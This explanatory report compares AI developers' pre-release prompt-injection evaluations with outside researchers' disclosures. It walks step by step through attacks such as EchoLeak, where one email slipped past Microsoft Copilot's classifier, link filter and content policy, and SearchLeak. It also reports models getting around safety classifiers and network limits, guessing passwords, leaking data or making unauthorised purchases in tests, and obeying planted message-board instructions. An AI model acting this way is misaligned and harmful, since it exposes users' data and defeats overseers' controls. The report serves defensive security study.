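# What independent security researchers find that AI developers' safety evaluations miss

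## Two ways of finding faults in an AI product

Before releasing a model, AI developers run or commission tests called pre-deployment evaluations. They publish the results in a system card, which also describes the model's protections. After release, researchers who do not work for the developer examine the products built on the model. Some find security flaws, report them privately to the company, and publish an account later. In 2025 and 2026, outside researchers described flaws in products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce, among others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also report, in varying detail, how well their models resist the type of attack that exploits these flaws.

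Independent researchers find flaws that developers' evaluations miss, in part because the two groups examine different things. Developers usually evaluate a model, while the flaws that researchers disclose are usually in a product, which has other parts besides the model.

### The parts of an email assistant

Take an assistant that reads a user's email, summarises it and drafts replies. The model at its centre takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a mailbox by itself. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions and a list of tools, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that anyone who evaluates an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps) is evaluating the harness and the model together.

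One connector links the assistant to the user's mail service, and others might link it to a calendar or cloud storage. The company may also add safeguards, meaning protections outside the model's training, such as a classifier that inspects incoming messages or blocks certain actions. The product is all of this plus the screen where the user reads the answer. The screen matters because displaying a picture can mean contacting an outside server.

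One model can act in many settings, or surfaces, such as a chat window, a web browser or a programmer's terminal. Often no single company controls the whole system. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. HubSpot's business agents, for instance, run on OpenAI's models inside templates that HubSpot wrote and its customers fill in. OpenAI can test the model, but it can't see what a particular customer has set up. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card for the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues find this gap worrying because behaviour that matters for safety arises from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its model.

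### Instructions hidden in ordinary content

An email assistant is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, which older mail software was not. Suppose a stranger sends the user a message asking the assistant to forward recent mail to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant's software passes the stranger's message to the model along with the user's request, and the model may act on the stranger's text as if the user had written it.

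Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built on GPT-4. They also foresaw that an assistant that both reads and sends email could spread a planted message from one user to the next, as a computer worm does.

Prompt injection works because of how language models process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (which gives only the initial of his surname), compares it with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Database engineers solved that problem by marking input as data, which the database engine then never executes. A language model has no equivalent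 marking. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training and filters can make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem completely.

Indirect prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into breaking its own rules. Here the user is the victim. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that people who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's embarrassment. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", also supplied the most widely used account of when it becomes dangerous. His "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities:

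- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

The email assistant has all three from a single connector, because the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send mail. In June 2025, Willison (2025) described a real case, EchoLeak, in which one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data.

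Removing any one of the three capabilities stops the theft but makes the assistant less useful. For example, an email assistant that ignores mail from strangers can't do much of its job. Companies therefore mostly try to block the routes through which data leaves. Willison observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected, usually in this way. The model remains just as likely to follow planted text, and the fix doesn't prevent harm that involves no data leaving, such as a false summary or a deleted message.

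The trifecta can also arise without any vendor designing it. A user who connects one company's mail tool to another's web tool may combine all three parts, and neither company will have tested the two tools together.

### From a test plan to a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that July, describes in fair detail how an evaluation comes about. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to testing models against thresholds for catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons, and it also has legal duties in California and the European Union. Anthropic saves copies of the model at several points in training and tests more than one, but most of the published results are for the final copy. It ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside testers contributed others. The chapter on agent safety has a section on prompt injection.

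To test the email assistant, an engineer would write a scenario with a mock inbox containing one planted message, a request for a summary, and a rule for scoring the result. Output varies from run to run, so the engineer would repeat the trial many times. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript, which records everything the assistant wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the test environment. For prompt injection, scoring the outcome is safer, because an assistant might describe its conduct as harmless even though it left a message in the mock outbox.

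The usual result is an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The two can differ widely. In one coding test of Opus 5, with extra safeguards off, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the scenarios (32.5%).

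An evaluation can give a good estimate of how often a known type of attack works in a known setting, but it reveals little about settings that nobody thought to test.

### From a finding to a public record

For a security disclosure, a researcher looks for an attack that works on the finished product, demonstrates it and writes it up. The demonstration shows that the attack worked on a certain date, but often not how frequently it would succeed. A product can therefore have a very low attack success rate and still be vulnerable to a demonstrated attack. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that reports about a model's outputs include how often the bad output appears, which would make demonstrations easier to compare with success rates.

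In coordinated disclosure, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defines it, the finder tells the vendor about the flaw and suggests a publication date, and the two then negotiate the timing, sometimes through a third party. CERT/CC, a long-standing American centre, often acts as that third party. In what the security world calls "responsible" disclosure, the finder instead sets the timetable and expects the vendor to adapt. EchoLeak was reported to Microsoft in January 2025 and described publicly about five months later, in June, by which time the fix was in place.

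Many disclosed flaws receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describe the programme as voluntary and international. The non-profit MITRE and a group of authorised bodies, many of them software vendors, assign the numbers, according to the US standards institute NIST. A separate score, CVSS, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker can reach it, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much data or control is at stake.

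The catalogue was developed for ordinary software, and models fit it badly. The CVE Board's AI working group believes that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, according to the Board's minutes. NVIDIA goes further, arguing that a model's statistical tendencies, including its susceptibility to hostile input, are not vulnerabilities under the CVE definition and that application designers must deal with them. NVIDIA develops models itself, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument is a reasonable reading of the catalogue's purpose.

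If an email assistant obeys a planted message and then leaks data through an image, the faulty image handling is a natural candidate for a CVE number, but the obedience is not. System cards focus more on the model's behaviour. CVE entries and system cards are therefore likely to match poorly, and some of the mismatch comes from these differences in what gets recorded, not from careless testing.

### Who the outside researchers are

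Longpre and Appel arrange evaluators by their distance from the developer, from in-house staff to contractors to people with no contract. An outside researcher is any evaluator the developer does not employ. The term covers both paid contractors and strangers with ordinary accounts, who have very different access and incentives.

Academics mostly test what any customer can use, or imitations they build themselves. The 2023 paper came from Saarland University and the CISPA research centre in Germany, and a security company, sequire technology. Academics advance their careers by publishing, which tends to favour new classes of attack over further examples of old ones. They also run legal risks, because a developer's terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection.

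Security firms have similar access and a commercial motive. Aim Labs, which found EchoLeak, belonged to a company that sold protection for AI systems. Noma Security, which reported a data leak in Salesforce's Agentforce in 2025, also sells such protection. Alarming findings are good advertising for these firms, so their claims about severity call for some caution. It is easier to accept that a flaw existed when the vendor fixes it, as Microsoft and Salesforce both did. Independent researchers work in much the same way for reputation and bug bounties, the rewards some companies pay for reports of flaws.

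Government institutes can get much more access to a developer's systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the American and British institutes examined several early versions of its classifiers against jailbreaking before Anthropic deployed them, and found weaknesses both before and after release. The institutes have no product to sell, but they depend on agreements with the developer for this access, and the developer wrote the published description of the work.

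Developers also pay outside red-teamers to attack their systems. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of such work by over 400 external testers, or roughly twelve hours each. Paid testers may see a model before the public does, but the client normally sets the scope, and a firm that hopes for another contract has some reason to stay on good terms with the client. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", where a classifier replaces the user's approval of each action. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts against three Claude models succeeded. He found this encouraging but still asked for more independent confirmation, which seems fair for a test with one client and 72 scenarios.

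### What it means to miss a flaw

When an outsider publishes a flaw, it is tempting to conclude that the developer's evaluation missed it. "Missed" can describe three quite different situations.

The developer may never have tested for the flaw. Perhaps it evaluated the email assistant's model with a plain text inbox and never tried the version that displays pictures. A better score on that test would not have ruled out the flaw.

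The developer may instead have run a test, but under easier conditions than real use. The mock inbox might have contained only well-known attacks, or the attacker might have had a single try and no chance to learn from failure. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Tests can also be harder than real use in some respects, so each condition has to be compared separately. Anthropic's automated attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, which a real attacker usually could not do unnoticed. The same test can still be easier than real use if the assistant has fewer connectors.

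The last possibility is that the developer found the problem and accepted the risk. Nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection, so any company that ships an email assistant accepts some risk of it, and David C advises treating what remains as a risk to manage. Sometimes the acceptance is visible. While working on a fix, Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue in its coding tool Antigravity, ineligible for a reward. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that restricts outgoing network requests, but left it optional because it makes the product less useful. Willison infers that the default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

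Other cases are harder to classify because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company weighed a risk before release or settled on its position when a researcher reported it. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page* reports that Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, got the agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, and that Anthropic told him the behaviour was working as designed.

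A gap in a system card doesn't prove that the developer ran no test. Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results in an article about auto mode, weeks after the Opus 5 card. Companies also know of flaws they have not announced. In July, Willison (2026) described how Ayush Paul had found a way to extract personal details from Claude's chat product. Anthropic declined to pay a bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic also marked a report of a hole in Claude Code's network restrictions as a duplicate, although another outsider may have reported it first.

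In their index, Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they saw no public information and "none" only where they confirmed that nothing existed. They found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, but some of those agents may have had unpublished results. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

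## What developers test before release

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, is more than 190 pages long, and about seven of those pages cover prompt injection. Anthropic reports results for three attack surfaces, each with and without safeguards, and states how many attempts the attacker had, so readers can redo the arithmetic.

### Dangers from the user and from the model

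Most of the card covers dangers that come from the person using the model or from the model itself. In the chapter on catastrophic risk, Anthropic assumes that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and it applies safeguards to match. It concluded that Opus 5 can't replace the few specialists needed to develop a new kind of weapon. The chapter also covers whether the model could greatly speed up or take over Anthropic's own research. For models that don't advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip the most laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps real people with a task, because the results probably wouldn't change its conclusion.

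The cyber chapter covers tests of how well Opus 5 finds and exploits weaknesses in other people's software, including the Firefox browser. It contains five capability benchmarks, and the UK AI Security Institute also tested the model on simulated networks. These tests don't assess the security of Anthropic's own products, so Claude's apps could have serious vulnerabilities even if the results are reassuring.

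For harmful requests, Anthropic tests a finished product as well as the bare model. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 responded appropriately 69% of the time when testers reached it through the API, the interface that software developers use, with no added instructions. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, the figure was 90%. Each figure has a margin of error of nine points either way, so the exact gap is uncertain. Both tests used the same model, but claude.ai adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to every conversation. Anthropic had revised that prompt before release after finding that the model's answers were too long and sometimes too detailed. Companies that build their own products on the API have to write their own instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable protections.

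As part of its agentic safety testing, Anthropic gave 61 malicious requests to Opus 5 in Claude Code, ten times each, and the model refused 89% of the time. On 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, it refused 93.75%. Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards that may apply in released products.

The alignment assessment takes up 41 pages, far more than agentic safety. It covers whether the model deceives people, pursues hidden goals or undermines oversight. Anthropic says this work focuses largely on the model itself, in a variety of software set-ups, rather than on products such as the Claude app or Claude Code. That is a reasonable way to study a model's dispositions, but it provides weak evidence about any one product.

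Some of the alignment evidence comes from real use. Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Opus 5 and found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In one case, an early version guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out of a service. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, and nobody had attacked it.

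### Weak spots in coding and computer use

Only the prompt injection tests involve a third party who attacks the user through the model. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts. "Probes" are classifiers that inspect what a tool returns, such as a file or a web page, before the model acts on it. "Auto mode" adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

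| Surface | Size of test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts; 13 scenarios | Probes: 0.18% of attempts; 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts; 1 scenario | Probes: 0.25% of attempts; 1 scenario |
| Browser use | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% of attempts; 11 scenarios | Auto mode: no successes |

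For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade improves its planted instructions over many rounds, using search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. It succeeded in about 45 of 8,000 attempts (0.56%), across 13 of the 40 scenarios.

Shade's 45 successes all came in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Opus 5 failed three or four times on average in each of those 13, a rate of about 1.7%, and withstood all 200 attempts in each of the other 27. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the successes would probably have reached about two-thirds of them. The overall rate of 0.56% averages the two groups together. At a rate of 1.7%, an attacker who can keep trying has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts.

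The scenario-level rate is more relevant for an attacker targeting one particular company, since a single success may be enough. An attacker who plants text on a public web page needs it to work on as many agents as possible, since, as Anthropic points out, one such text can compromise any agent that processes it. Even for this attacker, 0.56% is a poor estimate of the share of agents that would be compromised, because it averages over all of Shade's attempts, including the bad ones, and a real attacker would publish the best text available.

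Shade had practised on the test scenarios, which favours the attacker, but it practised against earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Shade's practice also complicates the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, which failed in 7.03% of attempts and 23 scenarios. Anthropic doesn't name the earlier models, but if Opus 4.8 was one of them, part of the improvement may reflect attacks that fit the older model better.

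With probes on, the number of breached scenarios fell from 13 to four, and the number of successes fell from about 45 to about 14. Breached scenarios still had three or four successes each on average, so those that were still breached were about as vulnerable as before. Counts this small also vary by chance. When Anthropic turned the probes on for another model, Claude Mythos 5, the number of breached scenarios rose from eight to 11, although the share of successful attempts fell slightly.

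The computer-use test, in which the model works through a graphical screen, shows why both rates are necessary. The attempt-level rate, 0.54%, is almost the same as for coding, but all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. The probes halved the number of successes, but Shade still got through in one scenario. Opus 5 had many slight weaknesses in coding and a single larger one in computer use, a difference that the attempt-level rates alone don't show.

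With only 14 scenarios, one breach is statistically compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of vulnerable scenarios as high as 30%. Still, the improvement over earlier models is probably real. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases on this kind of surface without safeguards, and in 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and eight scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic may well have used a set of the same size.

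### Zero successes in a browser

Anthropic tested the model's browser use in 129 environments that the model had never seen in training, each with an attack by professional red-teamers. The model ran in the software of Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products. Anthropic selected environments in which the model was certain to view the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, where an agent might never open the hostile page. A program in each environment checked whether the attack had succeeded. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 11 of the environments. With auto mode, no attempts succeeded.

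The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes further than the data allow. If auto mode fails in a fraction *p* of scenarios like these, the chance that it withstands all 129 independent scenarios is (1 − *p*)^129, which is 5% when *p* is about 2.3%. So at 95% confidence, the result rules out a failure rate above roughly 2.3%, or one scenario in 43. That is a good result, but a lower failure rate could still matter for a product with many users.

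It is safer to base the limit on the number of scenarios than on all 1,290 attempts, because ten attempts at the same scenario aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. Without safeguards, about 48 successes were concentrated in 11 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded more than four times in ten. Counting every attempt would give a limit ten times lower.

The calculation also assumes that users meet scenarios of the same kind as the 129. Anthropic chose them for quality, so they aren't a random sample of the web. The result provides no limit for attacks by routes outside the set. For example, a fault in a browser extension's code could let an attacker in without the model reading a hostile page. The automatic checker probably also narrows the range of harms tested. A program can easily detect a payment or a leaked file, but a subtly false summary is much harder to score.

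Anthropic's earlier results are a reason for caution about any test that records no successful attacks. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding test in February, with no safeguards. By July, Opus 4.8 was failing in more than half of the coding scenarios. It seems more likely that the test had become harder than that the newer model was worse. Anthropic says that Claude models had reached the ceiling of most public benchmarks and that it keeps investing in attackers that adapt.

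A good score in coding is also a poor guide to how the same model will behave in a browser. Mythos 5 was among the more resistant models in coding, where 0.45% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards. In the browser test the figure was 29.7%, with 71 of the 129 scenarios breached. Extended thinking cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but in the browser the rate was higher with thinking (31.5%) than without (17.8%). There is no obvious reason why the coding or browser score should predict a model's behaviour with a mailbox.

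### What the Opus 5 results leave open

Anthropic reports browser-use results with no safeguards and with its strongest ones. Cowork never runs without safeguards, and sessions that don't use auto mode still have the probes. Anthropic left this middle configuration out of the browser test to compare the raw model with its safest set-up, so there is no published figure for people who work without auto mode. Their risk is presumably lower than 3.70% of attempts in scenarios like these, but nobody outside the company can say how much lower.

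Older results show that safeguards don't always make much difference. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 7.6% with the safeguards it had used until then. Improved safeguards lowered the rate to 1.4%. These rates can't be compared directly with those for Opus 5, because the attacker had 100 attempts per environment and Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered.

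Auto mode has two layers, one for incoming content and one for outgoing actions, and Anthropic describes them as failing independently. If they do, the combination should be much stronger than either layer alone. The browser test can't confirm that the failures are independent, because that requires cases in which at least one layer fails, and Anthropic published only the combined result. An attacker might defeat both layers with instructions that look harmless and lead to harmless-looking actions.

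In earlier cards, Anthropic had also reported results from a live bug bounty on its newest model at the time. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model, and it promised to update the card later. The prompt injection evidence at release came from Shade, the browser test and a benchmark built from attacks that people had written against other models.

Anthropic's card uses an email with hidden instructions to explain prompt injection, but Anthropic doesn't test email separately, as it does coding, computer use and browser use. Some of those tests may involve email, though reading a mailbox through a connector differs from viewing webmail on a screen, because the model receives the text directly and may have other connectors open.

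### How OpenAI's coverage differs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, covers many of the same dangers, with less detail on prompt injection and more on agents that overstep their instructions. The main prompt injection test uses GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated attacker. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is an average over queries, and OpenAI does not report results by surface or the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked. The 0.21% of attacks that succeeded could therefore be spread across many places, as in Anthropic's coding result, or all be in one place, as in the computer-use result.

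OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra had already been trained against the same kind of attacker used in the prompt injection test. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with GPT-Red's attacks. For jailbreaks, OpenAI addressed this problem by drawing half of its fixed prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training, but it describes no such precaution for the prompt injection test.

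Both companies also report results from a Gray Swan benchmark, but they use different sets of attacks. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol have a success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Opus 5's score from one card and Astra's from the other are therefore not directly comparable.

The most revealing prompt injection result in the Astra card may be one that OpenAI lists under communication between agents. Testers gave each model a browsing task on a machine that had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board. Messages on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access, among other things. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs and never followed these instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol interacted with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time.

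Sol withstood 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks but failed in 52% of cases in the message-board test, which also used planted instructions. The 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol fails in normal use, because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI designed the test after studying an incident in which its own agents had communicated in ways it did not intend. A developer with only the GPT-Red results would have judged Sol much more resistant to planted instructions.

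OpenAI also tested for harm when nobody is attacking. It placed models in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, project management and sales, and gave them ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Astra produced a bad outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. OpenAI then repeated the test with its default confirmation policy, which sets out when the agent must ask the user before acting. Sol's rate fell to 8.0%, but Astra's only to 3.0%, and Astra's rate of data leaks barely changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). These tasks are deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary offices should be lower. The test is closer to a whole product than the GPT-Red average, since it includes applications, permissions and the instructions that real users get, but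 no outsider tries to exploit them.

OpenAI openly acknowledges the limits of such tests. In another evaluation, it simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found roughly half as many serious warnings about misaligned behaviour as for Sol. It treats this result mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside customers use the model differently. Six days after publishing the card, it revised it to stress that a test without failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings.

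### Products and models that arrive later

Models and products now change too often for a single document to cover them. OpenAI added an appendix on two smaller GPT-6 models to the Astra card on 22 September, and another on "dots", its always-on agents, on 29 September. In October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra and has its own section on prompt injection. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Somebody who finds a flaw in an OpenAI product has to work out which model the product was using at the time, and then which of these documents applies.

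Dots, which run on Astra, show how much can change around a model. OpenAI launched them almost four weeks after it published the card. Each dot has its own computer and works across whatever apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), and a separate check takes place before a dot acts. Users choose which apps to connect, so OpenAI cannot test every combination in advance.

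New models can also be worse than old ones in some respects. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) relays seven headline findings from the GPT-6.2 card. One is that OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and responded by adjusting the models' refusals for high-risk requests. None of the seven concerns prompt injection, which had been among the headline improvements for Astra in September.

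Outside testers found another regression before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version in which OpenAI had switched off the separate biological classifiers, leaving only the model's own training to stop misuse. Unlike earlier models, that version rarely refused requests for help evading safety screening. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings within four days, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

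The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. Users were apparently never exposed to it, but one of the two layers protecting them had almost stopped working. A developer needs to test the model without production safeguards as well as the finished product, because either test can miss faults that the other would find.

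In the Astra card, OpenAI also reports retiring two older prompt injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models pass them almost every time. Anthropic retired a benchmark for the same reason. Tests this easy can still catch regressions like those above, even if they no longer help tell good models apart. OpenAI may well still run the old tests privately, but neither company's card now gives a separate figure for attacks that arrive through a connected mailbox or cloud drive.

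## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data theft through one email

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Through a connected mailbox, an attacker could use a single email to extract private data. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. It is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

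Microsoft had protected Copilot against planted instructions and data theft, so Aim had to get past several safeguards. Aim's published account shows what each one was for and why it didn't stop the attack.

### How the data got out

When a user asks a question, Copilot searches the user's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and passes whatever looks relevant to a language model. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, according to the discoverers' own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). This search lets Copilot answer questions about a company using information that was not in the model's training data, but it also places strangers' emails next to confidential documents in the model's input. Copilot retrieves only what the user has permission to see, but this did not stop Aim, because the user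 had permission to see both the emails and the documents.

Microsoft expected some of those emails to be hostile. Its XPIA ("cross-prompt injection attack") classifier is meant to block planted instructions in outside content before they reach the model. Aim's email got through because its instructions seemed to be addressed to the human recipient. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples for such classifiers. There is probably also a deeper problem, because real office mail is full of instructions to people, and a classifier strict enough to stop Aim's email might also stop a lot of legitimate mail.

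Once the model obeyed, the attacker still had to get the data out. Copilot couldn't send an email without the user's approval. But a web address can carry data in its text, and whoever runs the server at that address can read it. Microsoft therefore filtered links to outside sites out of Copilot's answers. The filter caught links written in the usual notation but missed those in another notation that the page also accepted.

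A link would have required the user to click, but the gap in the filter also applied to images, which a browser fetches as soon as it displays the page. The last barrier was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the page may load material. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch content from any address it received. The user's browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

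EchoLeak is partly a composition flaw, a weakness that appears only when acceptable components are combined. A service that fetches outside content is unremarkable on its own, but it becomes a risk when a page that displays confidential data is configured to trust it. But the hole in the link filter was an ordinary bug that a test of the filter alone could have found. By itself, it would have exposed only users who clicked on a strange link.

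Aim calls the attack "zero-click". SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot about something the email appeared to cover. Aim improved its chances by making the email relevant to several common workplace subjects. It also got Copilot to leave the email out of its cited sources, so the user would have had little reason to suspect it.

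Aim coined the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where an untrusted message makes a model draw on trusted data, and argued that these cases need their own protections. Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name. He seems to be right, since his "lethal trifecta" already describes the pattern, and Aim was selling protection against "scope violations" when it proposed the term.

### Who was at risk

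Microsoft said no customers were affected. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes a spokesperson thanking Aim for reporting the problem "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". The official vulnerability record, as it appears in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), also lists no known exploitation. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of anyone targeting customers, but that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations open to attack. Microsoft is in a good position to know whether anyone used the flaw, because the data would have passed through its own Teams service, but outsiders have to rely on its account.

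The two companies describe the possible damage differently. Ravia says the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1*, a later guide for customers, says EchoLeak could extract "limited data" under "certain conditions". Both descriptions can be accurate, because Copilot retrieves only a small part of a mailbox for any one question, but the attacker could have it pick out the most sensitive item.

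Aim has also given two different answers on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. According to the Q&A in Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. If so, customers had a defence, but it was off by default and made the assistant less useful.

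In the same guide, Microsoft says it "quickly" released updates. Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for a flaw like this. He said Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. He attributed part of the delay to finding the right teams inside Microsoft and explaining the flaw to them. That is plausible, because the attack ran through email, retrieval, Copilot's display and Teams. If no single team was responsible for that whole path when the report arrived, perhaps no team had been responsible for testing it.

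### Which defences would have worked

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives the fullest academic analysis of the flaw. The two George Washington University researchers worked from public accounts about two months after the disclosure. They did not discover the flaw or try to reproduce it, and their assessment of possible defences is theoretical, although they refer at one point to "our tests".

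They recommend, among other things:

- marking text from outside the organisation, and telling the model not to follow instructions in it
- keeping external content out of answers to internal questions unless the user asks for it
- checking the model's answer against a narrow set of permitted formats and links before displaying it
- restricting which servers the page can contact, and routing permitted images through a tightly controlled proxy
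- asking the user before Copilot contacts an outside server

These measures differ in how reliably they stop an attack. Microsoft (2025), in a post on its own defences a month after the disclosure, distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Marking external text is probabilistic, because the model still reads the text and may obey it. Microsoft's version of this is called Spotlighting. Microsoft classes the injection classifier as probabilistic too. A rule that stops the page from contacting an outside server is deterministic, and it works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

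Reddy and Gujral's ratings mostly follow this division. They expect network restrictions, a controlled image proxy and human approval to stop the zero-click theft, and marked text to fail. They also rate separating internal and external content as ineffective, which contradicts their statement elsewhere that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The statement is more convincing than the rating, because without the email in its context the model has no planted instructions to follow.

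Their confidence in a strict content security policy is also justified only if none of the services at the trusted domains will forward a request to an untrusted one. Microsoft already had such a policy, and it stopped the browser from contacting the attacker directly. Somebody has to check every service on the list of trusted domains, and check again whenever one of them gains a feature.

### SearchLeak

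In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a separate flaw in Copilot's enterprise search, which finds emails, meetings and files across an organisation. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses that did serious harm only when combined.

The attack began with a link to Microsoft's real search page. Such links can include a search term, and Copilot treated the term as instructions as well as something to look up. If a victim clicked the link, Copilot would carry out the attacker's request with the victim's permissions.

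Web developers have known about the other two kinds of weakness for years. Microsoft converted Copilot's answers into inert text so that a browser wouldn't act on anything dangerous in them, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The page displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so the browser could load an image before the conversion. The content security policy again blocked direct contact with the attacker's server, but it allowed Bing, whose image search would fetch a picture from any address.

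| | EchoLeak (2025) | SearchLeak (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker's text reached Copilot | In an email that Copilot retrieved | In a link to Copilot's search page |
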